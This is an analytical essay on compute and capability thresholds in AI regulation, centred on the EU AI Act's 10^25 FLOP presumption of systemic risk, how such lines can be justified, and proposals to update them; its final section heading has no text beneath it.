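# Compute and capability thresholds in AI governance, and what justifies them

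## What compute and capability thresholds are, and what can justify a sharp line

In AI governance, a threshold is a set value of some continuous quantity at which an AI developer takes on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities or guarding its files more closely. The European Union, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. AI companies' own safety policies contain capability thresholds, which apply when a model can give a stated level of help with, say, building a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks.

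Governments have long used thresholds elsewhere, such as speed limits, tax brackets and the blood-alcohol limit for drivers. In each case the quantity varies smoothly but the legal duty changes abruptly, which can be awkward. For example, two models trained with 9.9 × 10^24 and 10.1 × 10^24 operations fall on either side of the European line. They may be almost indistinguishable in use, but only the second brings its developer the extra duties. Whether that is a defect depends on what the line is for. Some lines mark a point where the danger changes. Others were chosen because the number is easy to check or agree on, and they can still be good rules.

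### Training compute and capability evaluations

Training a language model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in a format that can handle very large and very small values. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. A chip's performance has a similar abbreviation but is a speed, measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's performance would then be the car's speed. A single chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need more than 300 years to reach 10^25. Ten thousand such chips, running without pause, would need about twelve days. A threshold of 10^26 is ten times as high as one of 10^25.

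The usual compute estimate covers only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large, broad dataset. It leaves out later adjustments and failed experiments, and people disagree about what it should include.

Lawmakers care about this number because of scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as developers increase compute, data and model size. The model's capabilities, meaning the concrete tasks it can complete, also tend to grow, though less predictably. Compute is also a practical measure because a developer has to plan the total before training starts, so it knows in advance whether it will cross a threshold. An outsider can check the figure afterwards, for instance from the chip-hours that cloud companies already record for billing. Using a lot of compute is also expensive (Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,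 said GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop), so a high threshold mostly spares universities and small firms.

Regulators use compute as a proxy for the potential to cause harm because the two are correlated, but the correlation fails in known cases. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, used very little compute compared with a leading language model. MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, found tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours when researchers set it to look for the most poisonous compounds instead of the least. A compute threshold designed for large language models will miss tools like these, however dangerous they might be.

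The correlation between compute and capability also changes as algorithmic efficiency improves. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability developers can get from a given amount of compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research according to which better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months. If that rate held for three years, developers could reach the same capability with a sixteenth of the compute, and an unchanged threshold would correspond to a much more capable model.

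The alternative is to measure capability directly, with evaluations that test what a model can do. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a numerical score. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which experts probe a model for dangerous behaviour or ways around its safeguards. Evaluations measure something closer to the harm than compute does, but they come after the developer has paid for training. Scores shift when a prompt is reworded slightly or when test questions have leaked into the training data, and different testers can reach different answers about the same model. The most serious problem for a rule based on the results is that testers can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one, since a better prompt or a new tool may bring the ability out later.

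### Filters, triggers and limits on risk

Capability is also a proxy for risk. A model that could coach someone through making a toxin does more harm if there are many would-be poisoners and defences are weak. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore distinguishes compute and capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. Other industries already have risk thresholds; American aviation rules, for example, limit the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI version might cap how much a model increases the chance that criminals using it cause a given amount of economic damage.

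Compute, capability and risk are progressively closer to harm and harder to measure. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds as a first filter to pick out models for a closer look, and capability thresholds as the main trigger for extra safety measures. They think risk thresholds would be the ideal basis for deciding on those measures if anyone could estimate the risks reliably.

Much of the argument about thresholds depends on the difference between a trigger and an acceptance criterion. A trigger starts something, such as a test, a report or a safeguard. An acceptance criterion determines whether a risky activity may go ahead. An airport metal detector is a trigger. It constantly goes off for belts and keys, which is tolerable because the result is only a brief search. If the alarm alone barred people from flying, the same error rate would be indefensible. For the same reason,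 a crude proxy can serve as a trigger, but Koessler and colleagues say firmly that compute should never serve as an acceptance criterion.

Capability thresholds both trigger safeguards and determine which models may go ahead without them. Under a typical policy, the developer may proceed if the model is below the threshold, or if it is above the threshold and adequate safeguards are in place. A company that treats "below the threshold" as permission to release has accepted whatever risk remains below it, whether or not it ever estimated that risk.

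Risk is hard to estimate reliably enough to use directly as the basis for decisions. There is little data from past incidents, so estimates lean on modelling and expert opinion. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might attack and where society is vulnerable. A company whose release depends on a low estimate also has an incentive to produce one. Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise. A company first decides how much risk is too much. It then traces how a capability could lead to harm and works out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that amount, with and without safeguards. The company uses that level to inform its capability threshold, and uses the threshold to make everyday decisions. Koessler and colleagues criticize companies for having mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm without asking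 how likely that was.

### Lines where the hazard itself changes

The clearest justification for a sharp line is that it matches a sharp change in the world. Fissile material is the standard example. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows until something stops it if k is above 1. Over n generations, the number of neutrons is multiplied by k^n, so small differences in k around 1 have large effects. After a thousand generations, the neutron population falls to about 0.004% of its starting size if k is 0.99, but grows about 21,000-fold if k is 1.01.

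Even here, where the hazard has a true physical threshold, the legal limit need not match it, because the limit is set partly for safety margin and convenience. People who store nuclear fuel keep k some way below 1, because measurements have errors and the consequences of a mistake at 1 are severe. A limit on the *mass* of material is much easier to check but less directly tied to the physical threshold, since the mass at which k reaches 1 depends on the material's shape, its density and what surrounds it.

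The best candidate for something comparable in AI is what researchers call emergence, where a larger model can suddenly do something that smaller ones could not. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, and performance then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Sceptics reply that the jump comes from the scoring. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and only a fully correct answer gets credit. A model that gets each step right half the time, with independent errors, will solve about one problem in a thousand. If its accuracy per step rises gradually to 90%, it will solve about 35%, and this steady improvement will look like a jump when the scores are plotted against compute.

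This seems right, but it removes less of the hazard than it might appear to, because harm is often all-or-nothing too. Someone attempting a dangerous procedure with ten necessary steps gains little from help that fails on one of them, so the chance of success can rise steeply while the underlying skill improves smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* makes the related point that a discontinuous measure is often the one that matters.

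Researchers saw emergent jumps in ability at different amounts of compute for different tasks and models. A sharp rise in one ability might support a threshold on that ability, but it gives no reason to think that models in general become dangerous at a single amount of training compute.

### Lines where a safeguard starts to pay for itself

A sharp line can also be justified when harm rises smoothly, because safeguards are often all-or-nothing. For example, a company either runs an expensive set of tests or it doesn't. If a safeguard costs C for each model and removes a fraction r of the expected harm H(x), where x is the measured quantity, it is worth having when r × H(x) is greater than C. A safeguard that costs $2 million and halves the expected harm therefore pays for itself on any model whose expected harm exceeds $4 million.

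A line of this kind should move when the cost of safety changes. If the same safeguard now cost $1 million, it would be worth applying at $2 million of expected harm or more, even though the models had not changed. A line that tracked a physical bend would not move. So one way to tell which justification a regulator relies on is to ask what would make them change the number.

Safety regulators in several industries, including the British and American nuclear industries, combine this sort of reasoning with a fixed limit. Above an upper threshold, they treat a risk as unacceptable whatever it costs to remove. Between that and a lower threshold, operators must keep reducing the risk until further cuts would cost grossly more than the benefits are worth. This principle is called "as low as reasonably practicable". Critics call it vague, but it uses two thresholds because one number can't easily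 mark both the point where caution starts and the point where an activity has to stop.

In AI policy, this calculation is harder to carry out than to justify, because it requires an estimate of H(x), and nobody has a good one for rare and severe harms. Policymakers can be confident that a cost-benefit crossing exists and still have little idea where it is.

### Lines by convention

The drink-driving limit addresses a real hazard, but impairment grows with the amount of alcohol in the blood, and no particular level marks where the danger begins. In 2014 Scotland lowered its limit from 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood to 50, while England kept 80, so a driver under the limit in England can be over it in Scotland without being any more impaired. The exact figure is an administrative convention that lawmakers pick because police can test for it and everyone knows what it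 is.

The alternative would be to forbid driving while unfit and let a court decide each case. Lawyers call that kind of command a standard, and a numerical limit a rule. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content: officials settle what a rule requires before people act, while a judge or regulator settles what a standard requires afterwards, when applying it. Rules usually take more work to create, but standards usually take more work to use, both for people trying to work out what they may do and for whoever judges them later. Kaplow also argued that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to comply with it than to guess correctly what a standard requires.

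A precise rule is more worthwhile the more often people apply it, because officials only have to write it once. If a rule costs $10 million more to write than a vague standard but saves $100,000 each time someone applies it, it pays for itself after a hundred applications. Drink-driving law easily passes that test, because millions of drivers have to decide whether to have another drink. Frontier AI is a less obvious case, since only a few companies train the largest models. The better argument for a rule here is probably certainty. Before committing a very large sum to a training run, a developer wants to know which duties will follow, and it can calculate the run's compute in advance far more easily than it can predict a regulator's opinion of the finished model.

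A precise rule also locks in the understanding regulators had when they wrote it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) advises governments to begin mainly with broad principles for safe development, under close oversight, and to become more specific over time. It warns that detailed rules go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Its stated assumptions include that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to improve safety practices, and that regulators are better at judging those practices than at writing them. Someone who rejects these assumptions might reasonably want more rules sooner. A compute threshold is better suited to determining who has duties than what those duties are, so a law can use a precise number for the first and a broader standard for the second.

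Ease of checking explains why a line should be numerical, but not why people settle on one number out of many that would do about as well. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, offers a way to think about this. In his best-known illustration, as the American Economic Association recounts it, he asked students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. He called such an answer a focal point, a solution that stands out to everyone even though nobody has arranged it. He also applied the idea to enemies, and to how all sides in the Second World War refrained from using poison gas on the battlefield without ever negotiating over it. A complete ban has an obvious stopping place, whereas a partial ban would have required the sides to agree, in the middle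 of a war, on how much gas was "too much".

Round numbers are focal in the same way. If a legislature proposed 1.3 × 10^25 operations, people would ask why not 1.2 or 1.4, and each company would argue for the figure that suited it. A threshold of 10^25 leaves less room for haggling. The drawback is that the next equally prominent figure is ten times as high, so negotiators who stick to powers of ten cannot make smaller adjustments.

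Convention influences thresholds even where regulators limit risk directly. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have reviewed and copied thresholds from other industries or countries, which may be why so many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. For accidents that kill a thousand people, there is no standard figure, and the thresholds in one survey ranged from one in a million per year to one in a hundred billion. In a smaller example, the American rocket launch industry once had separate limits for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, each of 30 in a million. To simplify licensing, it replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. This was a round number about a tenth higher than the old total of 90, but it would be odd to call the new limit unprincipled for that reason.

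### The price of misses and false alarms

Every threshold based on a proxy covers some harmless cases (over-inclusion) and leaves out some harmful ones (under-inclusion). Moving the threshold usually reduces one error but increases the other.

An invented example shows how to weigh them. Suppose there are 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and a regulator can choose between two lines. A high line covers 8 of the dangerous models and 12 of the harmless ones. A low line covers all 10 dangerous models and 30 harmless ones. Write M for the cost of missing a dangerous model and F for the cost of a false alarm, meaning the burden of applying the duties to a harmless one. The high line then costs 2M + 12F in mistakes, and the low line costs 30F. The low line is better when

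30F < 2M + 12F, which is to say M > 9F.

Lowering the line catches two more dangerous models and adds 18 false alarms, or nine for each extra dangerous model caught. If each false alarm leads to a $1 million round of testing, the lower line is worth having only if missing a dangerous model costs more than $9 million. A miss seems likely to cost well over that if the model could help cause mass casualties, but it may not if the danger is a modest amount of extra fraud.

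Where the line should go depends heavily on what happens when a model crosses it. If crossing it triggers a test, F is the cost of the test. If crossing it blocks a release, F includes everything useful the harmless model would have done, so a miss must be correspondingly worse to justify the lower line. For the same models and dangers, a threshold that triggers testing should therefore be lower than one that blocks release. The example also assumes that the safeguard prevents all the harm from any dangerous model it covers. If it works only half the time, catching two more dangerous models prevents the harm from only one on average, and a miss must be more than 18 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the lower line.

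The number of models a regulator can oversee is also limited. The low line gives it 40 models to oversee and the high line 20. Even if the line stays fixed, that workload can grow as more models cross it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, compared with more than 200 by the time of writing.

### Why an arbitrary number does not make an arbitrary rule

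Usually nobody can say why a threshold is 10^25 and not slightly more or less. Critics often complain about this, but they confuse the choice of an exact number with the choice to have a line at all.

With no line, all 10 dangerous models among the same 100 go unexamined, for a loss of 10M. The high line's loss is 2M + 12F, which is smaller whenever a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Covering every model would mean a loss of 90F, always worse than the low line's 30F. So across a wide range of views about how bad each error is, *some* line is better than regulating nothing or everything, and people who accept that can still disagree about which of the two lines is better.

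Small errors in placing a line also tend to matter little, at least when harm rises smoothly. Near the point where a safeguard's benefit begins to exceed its burden, the two are almost equal, so a slightly misplaced line misclassifies only a few models, and each mistake is small. If the line is twice as far off, it misclassifies about twice as many models and the average mistake is about twice as bad, so the loss is roughly four times as large. It is therefore a weak objection that the threshold could have been 10% higher, but a regulator should be able to explain why it isn't a hundred times higher, and an appeal to convention isn't enough to do that.

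The exact placement of a threshold matters more where risk changes sharply, because being slightly on the wrong side can be catastrophic. It also matters more if people change their behavior in response to the threshold.

### Bunching

Economists who study how people respond to tax thresholds distinguish a kink, where the rate on each *additional* unit goes up, from a notch, where crossing the line abruptly changes the total bill. Pakistan's income tax had many notches, because moving into a higher bracket raised the tax rate on a person's whole income. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied how people responded, using the records of all the country's personal income tax filers from 2006 to 2008.

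Suppose people pay 5% of their income in tax if they earn up to 100,000 rupees, and 10% of their whole income if they earn more. Someone who earns 100,000 keeps 95,000, while someone who earns 101,000 keeps only 90,900. A person has to earn about 105,600 to take home as much as someone who earns 100,000. Economists call the range in between strictly dominated, because anyone in it could work less and have more money. The theory predicts that this range will be empty and that people will bunch at or just below the cut-off. Some people who would otherwise earn more than 105,600 will join them, because the little they would gain by earning more isn't worth the effort.

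Kleven and Waseem found sharp bunching below the notches and a shortage of people above them, most clearly among the self-employed. But about 90% of wage earners in the dominated ranges, and 50 to 80% of the self-employed, had not responded to the notches, and the evidence suggested that inattention and poor knowledge of the tax system were important reasons. They estimated that without such frictions, bunching would have been ten times as large among wage earners and two to five times as large among the self-employed. The underlying sensitivity to tax rates was still small, but notches distort behaviour anyway because the jump in tax at the line is so large.

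A typical AI threshold is a notch, because one more training operation can trigger an entire package of duties. The Pakistani estimates can't be applied directly to AI, but the frictions that hinder people from staying below a notch are plausibly weaker there. Frontier developers are few, have lawyers, and plan their compute before they start training. Companies have already designed chips to fit just under export limits.

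Whether bunching is a problem depends on what people change to stay below the line. If a driver stops at one glass because of the limit, the limit is working. If a developer trains a smaller and less capable model, the public may get some of the safety the rule was meant to provide, though it also loses whatever the larger model would have offered. Bunching is a problem when the measured quantity changes but the hazard does not. Tax data show both kinds of response. Kleven and Waseem attribute about two-thirds of the wage earners' response to real changes in earnings, which leaves about a third as changes in what people reported. They also found people shifting income between wages and self-employment to pay less tax under a rule that depended on the mix of the two. An AI developer could similarly split a training run into parts, outsource some of it, or move work into a category that the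 official total leaves out.

Regulators can respond by watching for signs of evasion below the line, or by adding a second criterion that is harder to adjust at the same time. They can also phase duties in, so that crossing each line adds fewer of them. When Pakistan let wage earners choose an alternative tax schedule in 2008, in effect replacing notches with kinks, the bunching at the old cut-offs disappeared and the new kinks produced little or none. However, phasing duties in gives up some of the simplicity that made a single number attractive, and each extra tier needs its own justification.

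### Questions for any particular threshold

The same questions apply to a law that counts operations and to a company policy that describes a dangerous skill:

- What is measured? It might be compute, a chip's performance, a test score or expert judgement, and the number of steps between that quantity and an actual harm varies a great deal.
- What mechanism is claimed? A hazard mechanism is the causal route by which more of the measured quantity produces more harm. Some lines come with a detailed one, and others rest on the general observation that bigger models can do more.
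- What evidence places the line *there*? Evidence that harm increases with the quantity is a reason to have a line somewhere. Putting it at one value takes a bend in the curve, an estimate of costs and benefits, or an honest appeal to convention.
- What happens at the margin? This covers the harmless cases just above the line, the dangerous ones just below it, and what developers do to get from one side to the other.

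## The European Union's line at 10^25 operations

The European threshold is in Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. It concerns general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Every company that puts such a model on the EU market, called a provider in the Act, has some basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Article 51 identifies a smaller group of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose providers have to do much more.

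### How a model enters the group

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to the group if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators can assess with benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, so nobody has to run a benchmark first.

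The provider must then notify the European Commission. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider has two weeks from when the model meets the threshold, or from when it becomes known that the model will. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins, a developer can be sure the model will meet the threshold. It adds that a notification at that stage may not help much with assessing risk, because there is no trained model to examine yet.

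A provider can use the notification to rebut the presumption. It would mainly argue that the model, despite its compute, does not match the most advanced ones, though the European Commission also allows other arguments that a model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider can't safely delay the work while it waits for an answer.

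A model below the line is included only if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who help with enforcement. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider. The list, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* page reproduces, begins with the number of parameters (the adjustable values a model learns in training), the quality or size of the training data, and compute. It also includes the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it.

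So two similar models on either side of the line could in principle end up with the same duties, but the line determines who has to make the case. A company whose model is above the line has to persuade the Commission that it is unremarkable. Otherwise, the Commission has to establish that the model is remarkable, which takes staff and time for every model it examines, so I expect far more models to be covered by the presumption than by designation.

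Providers in the group have to test the model with standardised methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They also have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft. Openly released models lose their exemptions. Crossing the line triggers this scrutiny but does not forbid a release. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

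### A comparison with the most advanced models

Lawmakers defined "high impact" capabilities by comparison with other models, not by harm. The Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, describes them as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The 10^25 threshold therefore stands for closeness to the frontier, and lawmakers did not have to measure a hazard to set it.

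This has some odd results. Suppose the best model of 2023 could give real help to a would-be poisoner, and ten better models appear by 2026. The old model is still just as useful to the poisoner, but it no longer matches the most advanced models, so its provider has a good argument for having it removed from the group. Conversely, the best model in the world would meet the definition even if it were harmless.

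The reasoning is that people know least about the newest models. The European Commission's 2025 Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, justifies the focus on the most advanced models by saying that they may pose novel risks, and it adds that society may adapt to models as they become familiar. That is a reasonable basis for scrutinizing new models. It works less well for the harms the document gives as examples, such as lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, because a model that lowers those barriers still does so after a better one comes out.

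### How lawmakers arrived at the figure

The Commission briefly explained the threshold in 2023. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) quotes it as saying that the threshold approximated the compute used to train the most advanced models to date, and that the capabilities of models above it were "not yet well enough understood". Erben and colleagues give much the same account, but they say only that this was likely the purpose.

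The more detailed technical work came afterwards. The Joint Research Centre began its study of the relevant chapter only after the Council and Parliament, the EU's two lawmaking bodies, reached a final agreement in December 2023. The preamble calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" that is expected to change. This suggests that the threshold is a convention, a round number lawmakers chose because it was close to the training compute of the leading models. They don't seem to have claimed that models become dangerous at 10^25, and they arguably didn't need to for a rule that starts with a notification.

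People disagreed about whether any model had reached the line. Cohere, an AI company, wrote in July 2024 that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds then in force. But Erben and colleagues estimate that training Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released that year, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU threshold.

### Whether compute is a good enough proxy

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is the best available first filter for general-purpose models. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, which makes them more useful to people with bad intentions. More people also rely on them, so failures matter more. Compute is known in advance and easy to check, and its cost keeps small companies out of scope. The European Commission estimated that a training run at the 10^25 threshold costs tens of millions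 of euros.

Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, published an essay the same year against using compute thresholds to govern AI. Cohere's primer for policymakers draws on her essay and begins with the correlation between compute and capability, pointing out that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B.

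These examples are weaker evidence than they appear because they compare models by parameter count, not compute. Compute depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much as a large one trained on little. The better-performing models were also newer. Heim and Koessler claim that more compute gives more capability *for a given architecture and training algorithm*, and a comparison across generations mixes the effect of compute with that of better methods. But a fixed threshold also has to cover models from different generations, so the examples are still evidence against leaving it unchanged.

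Cohere also points out that developers can improve a model without a matching increase in training compute, by cleaning the data, fine-tuning the model, letting it use tools or having it reason step by step. Heim and Koessler accept this, and cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. With a twentyfold gain, a model trained with 10^24 operations, below the EU threshold, would perform like an unimproved one trained with 2 × 10^25, above it. The problem is smaller if every developer uses the same techniques, because the models' ranking then stays roughly the same, and a test of closeness to the frontier depends on that ranking.

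Cohere also objects that more compute sometimes makes a model worse, at least on particular tasks. Erben and colleagues partly confirm the underlying worry, reporting that compute helps predict average performance over many tasks but doesn't reliably predict performance on any one of them. The average may be enough to label a model "among the most advanced", but it may not be enough to judge a specific danger, because someone trying to make a pathogen cares about only a handful of tasks. This seems to me the strongest of the objections, and it explains why a compute threshold can't replace tests for particular capabilities.

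Cohere also argues that even a perfect measure of capability would not capture risk, because it would leave out where people use a model, what data it learned from and how much work went into making it safe. Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They argue, as does Koessler's paper on risk thresholds, that regulators should use compute to decide which models to examine, not which safeguards to require. They think most rules on AI should not depend on compute at all. The Act largely follows this division, although it uses the same threshold to trigger both the duty to look for risks and the duty to reduce them.

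Cohere also warns that developers will work around the threshold without addressing the risk. Heim and Koessler reply that a developer who trains with less compute generally gets a less capable and therefore less risky model. Their reply applies only if the developer actually uses less compute, rather than exploiting how it is counted, so the counting rules are important.

Heim and Koessler say that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what compute thresholds are for, but the two sides differ only modestly on policy. Cohere suggests thresholds that change over time and additional measures alongside compute, and Heim and Koessler support both. They disagree about whether compute is good enough to be the measure used first. Heim and Koessler have the stronger argument here, since capability tests need a trained model and user counts need a released one. Hooker's objections are stronger against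 a threshold that is never updated.

### How a fixed number ages

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. The largest training runs keep growing, so the threshold falls further behind the frontier. Algorithms also become more efficient, so a model trained with less compute than the threshold can do what once required more.

A simple model shows how far these pull apart. Let C be a model's training compute and A the efficiency of current methods, with A equal to 1 in 2023. Suppose that capability depends only on the product A × C, and that the best models of 2023 stood exactly at 10^25. To match those models in a later year, a developer needs

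A × C ≥ 10^25, or C ≥ 10^25 / A.

A threshold that tracks a constant level of capability therefore has to fall as efficiency improves. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a capability that took 10^25 operations in 2023 takes about 3.7 × 10^23 in 2026. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the figure is about 4.6 × 10^22.

Now write C* for the compute of the best current model. Its developer has today's methods too, so matching it requires

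A × C ≥ A × C*, or C ≥ C*.

A threshold that follows the frontier has to rise with the compute used in the largest training runs, which Heim and Koessler estimate grows about fourfold a year. Efficiency gains don't change this, at least if all developers have the same methods, because everyone benefits equally.

| Year | Line that follows the frontier (4× a year) | Line at constant capability (3× efficiency a year) | Line at constant capability (6× efficiency a year) |
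|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2024 | 4 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2025 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 2026 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

In 2023, a regulator could have chosen 10^25 operations either because it marked the frontier or because it marked a worrying level of ability. By 2026, those two reasons would lead to thresholds at least 1,700 times apart. The Act's definition of high impact supports a threshold that tracks the frontier, but its examples of harm fit better with one based on ability.

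The efficiency figures are uncertain. The nine-month doubling that *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites works out at about 2.5 times a year, which would reduce 10^25 operations to roughly 6 × 10^23 after three years. Over the same period, the difference between threefold and sixfold annual improvement changes the answer by a factor of eight. Measuring the rate properly would mean training models repeatedly with individual improvements removed. Erben and colleagues describe the cost of such experiments as prohibitive and ask whether the enforcement authorities could pay for some of them. They illustrate the general trend with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer trained it on 2,048 chips. Meta used 16,384 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B.

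Growth in compute also brings more companies over the line. If everyone's training runs grow fourfold a year, a company that uses a tenth as much compute as the leaders will reach 10^25 about 20 months after they do, and one that uses a hundredth will reach it about 40 months after. A run of 10^25 operations also costs less each year, so more small firms can afford one and the threshold gradually stops excluding them. In 2025 the European Commission said that a handful of companies developed the models in the group. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the line in the following months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), a report for the regulatory news service MLex.

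### Proposals to move the line

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do so by delegated act, a kind of secondary law that does not require reopening the whole Act. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change, but doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall, or set a timetable.

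Erben, Heim and colleagues recommend raising the line to 10^26. They think 10^25 covers too many models, including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. They think regulators should aim for the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also want the line reviewed twice a year in light of how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and what is known about efficiency.

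The case for concentrating on a few models is strong if the authorities can only examine a few properly. The argument about earlier generations needs more care, because a line at 10^26 would exempt new models as well as old ones trained with the same amount of compute that people have used for years without disaster. With efficiency improving threefold a year, a model trained in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations can do what would have taken about 8 × 10^26 in 2023, far beyond anything in the generation that experience has shown to be tolerable. Whether the line should cover such a model depends on which of the two regulators is right about the line's purpose.

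A single increase would also soon be outdated, because at fourfold growth a year the largest runs grow tenfold in about 20 months. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that the threshold could move automatically, for example by staying one order of magnitude below the largest known training run. On the assumptions in the table, that would have put it at 6.4 × 10^25 in 2026. However, one company's enormous run would then lift the duties from its competitors, even though their models had not changed. Developers planning a run would also have to guess what others were about to do, so they would lose some of the certainty that made a numerical threshold attractive. Tying the threshold to the average trend of frontier models, which Erben and colleagues consider more robust, would reduce both problems.

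Heim and Koessler are less definite about which way the line should move. Better algorithms or more attackers would be a reason to lower it. Evidence that the models in scope pose little risk, a growing burden on smaller companies and the regulator, or stronger defences would be a reason to raise it.

France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers in deep learning, also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebuttal. Providers can already contest the presumption when they notify, so the experts presumably wanted a more developed process. The governments and the experts had different aims and may not have agreed on what the threshold should measure.

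The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules. It had still not committed to an update in April 2026, when Bertuzzi described the question as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market. Its published position is that it could change the value, add further thresholds, or do both. With extra thresholds, it could keep the notification requirement at 10^25 and apply the more demanding duties only above a higher threshold. This fits the principle that false alarms are more acceptable when the consequences are light.

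### Counting users

Compute is a poor guide to harms that come from a model's popularity. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another of the external studies for the Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose measuring these harms by reach, which they define as the number of people who interact directly with a model. They are concerned about bias. A chatbot that leans slightly towards one political view, or repeats a stereotype, has a small effect on each user, and the effects add up across society.

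If a biased answer changes the mind of one user in a thousand, a model with 10,000 users changes ten minds and a model with 50 million changes 50,000, even if it is far from the frontier. Röttger and colleagues think reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so these harms are probably less severe than those of frontier capabilities, but they consider it almost certain that the harms are already happening.

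The Act already has a threshold based on the number of users. Under Annex XIII, the Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This is one criterion for designation and isn't sufficient by itself. The effect in the example grows linearly with the number of users, with no jump at 10,000, so the figure is as much a convention as 10^25. Röttger and colleagues would have providers report monthly user numbers. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, the scheme would exempt providers with only a few thousand users, while models that reach millions could face more oversight.

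The Act is unclear on whether regulators can designate an ordinary chatbot because it has many users. It defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which seems to exclude a model with modest capabilities. But the preamble treats significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, and Röttger and colleagues conclude that a reach criterion is feasible under the Act. Reach can add models to the group later, but it can't replace compute as an early filter because nobody knows before a model's release how many users it will have.

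### The position in December 2026

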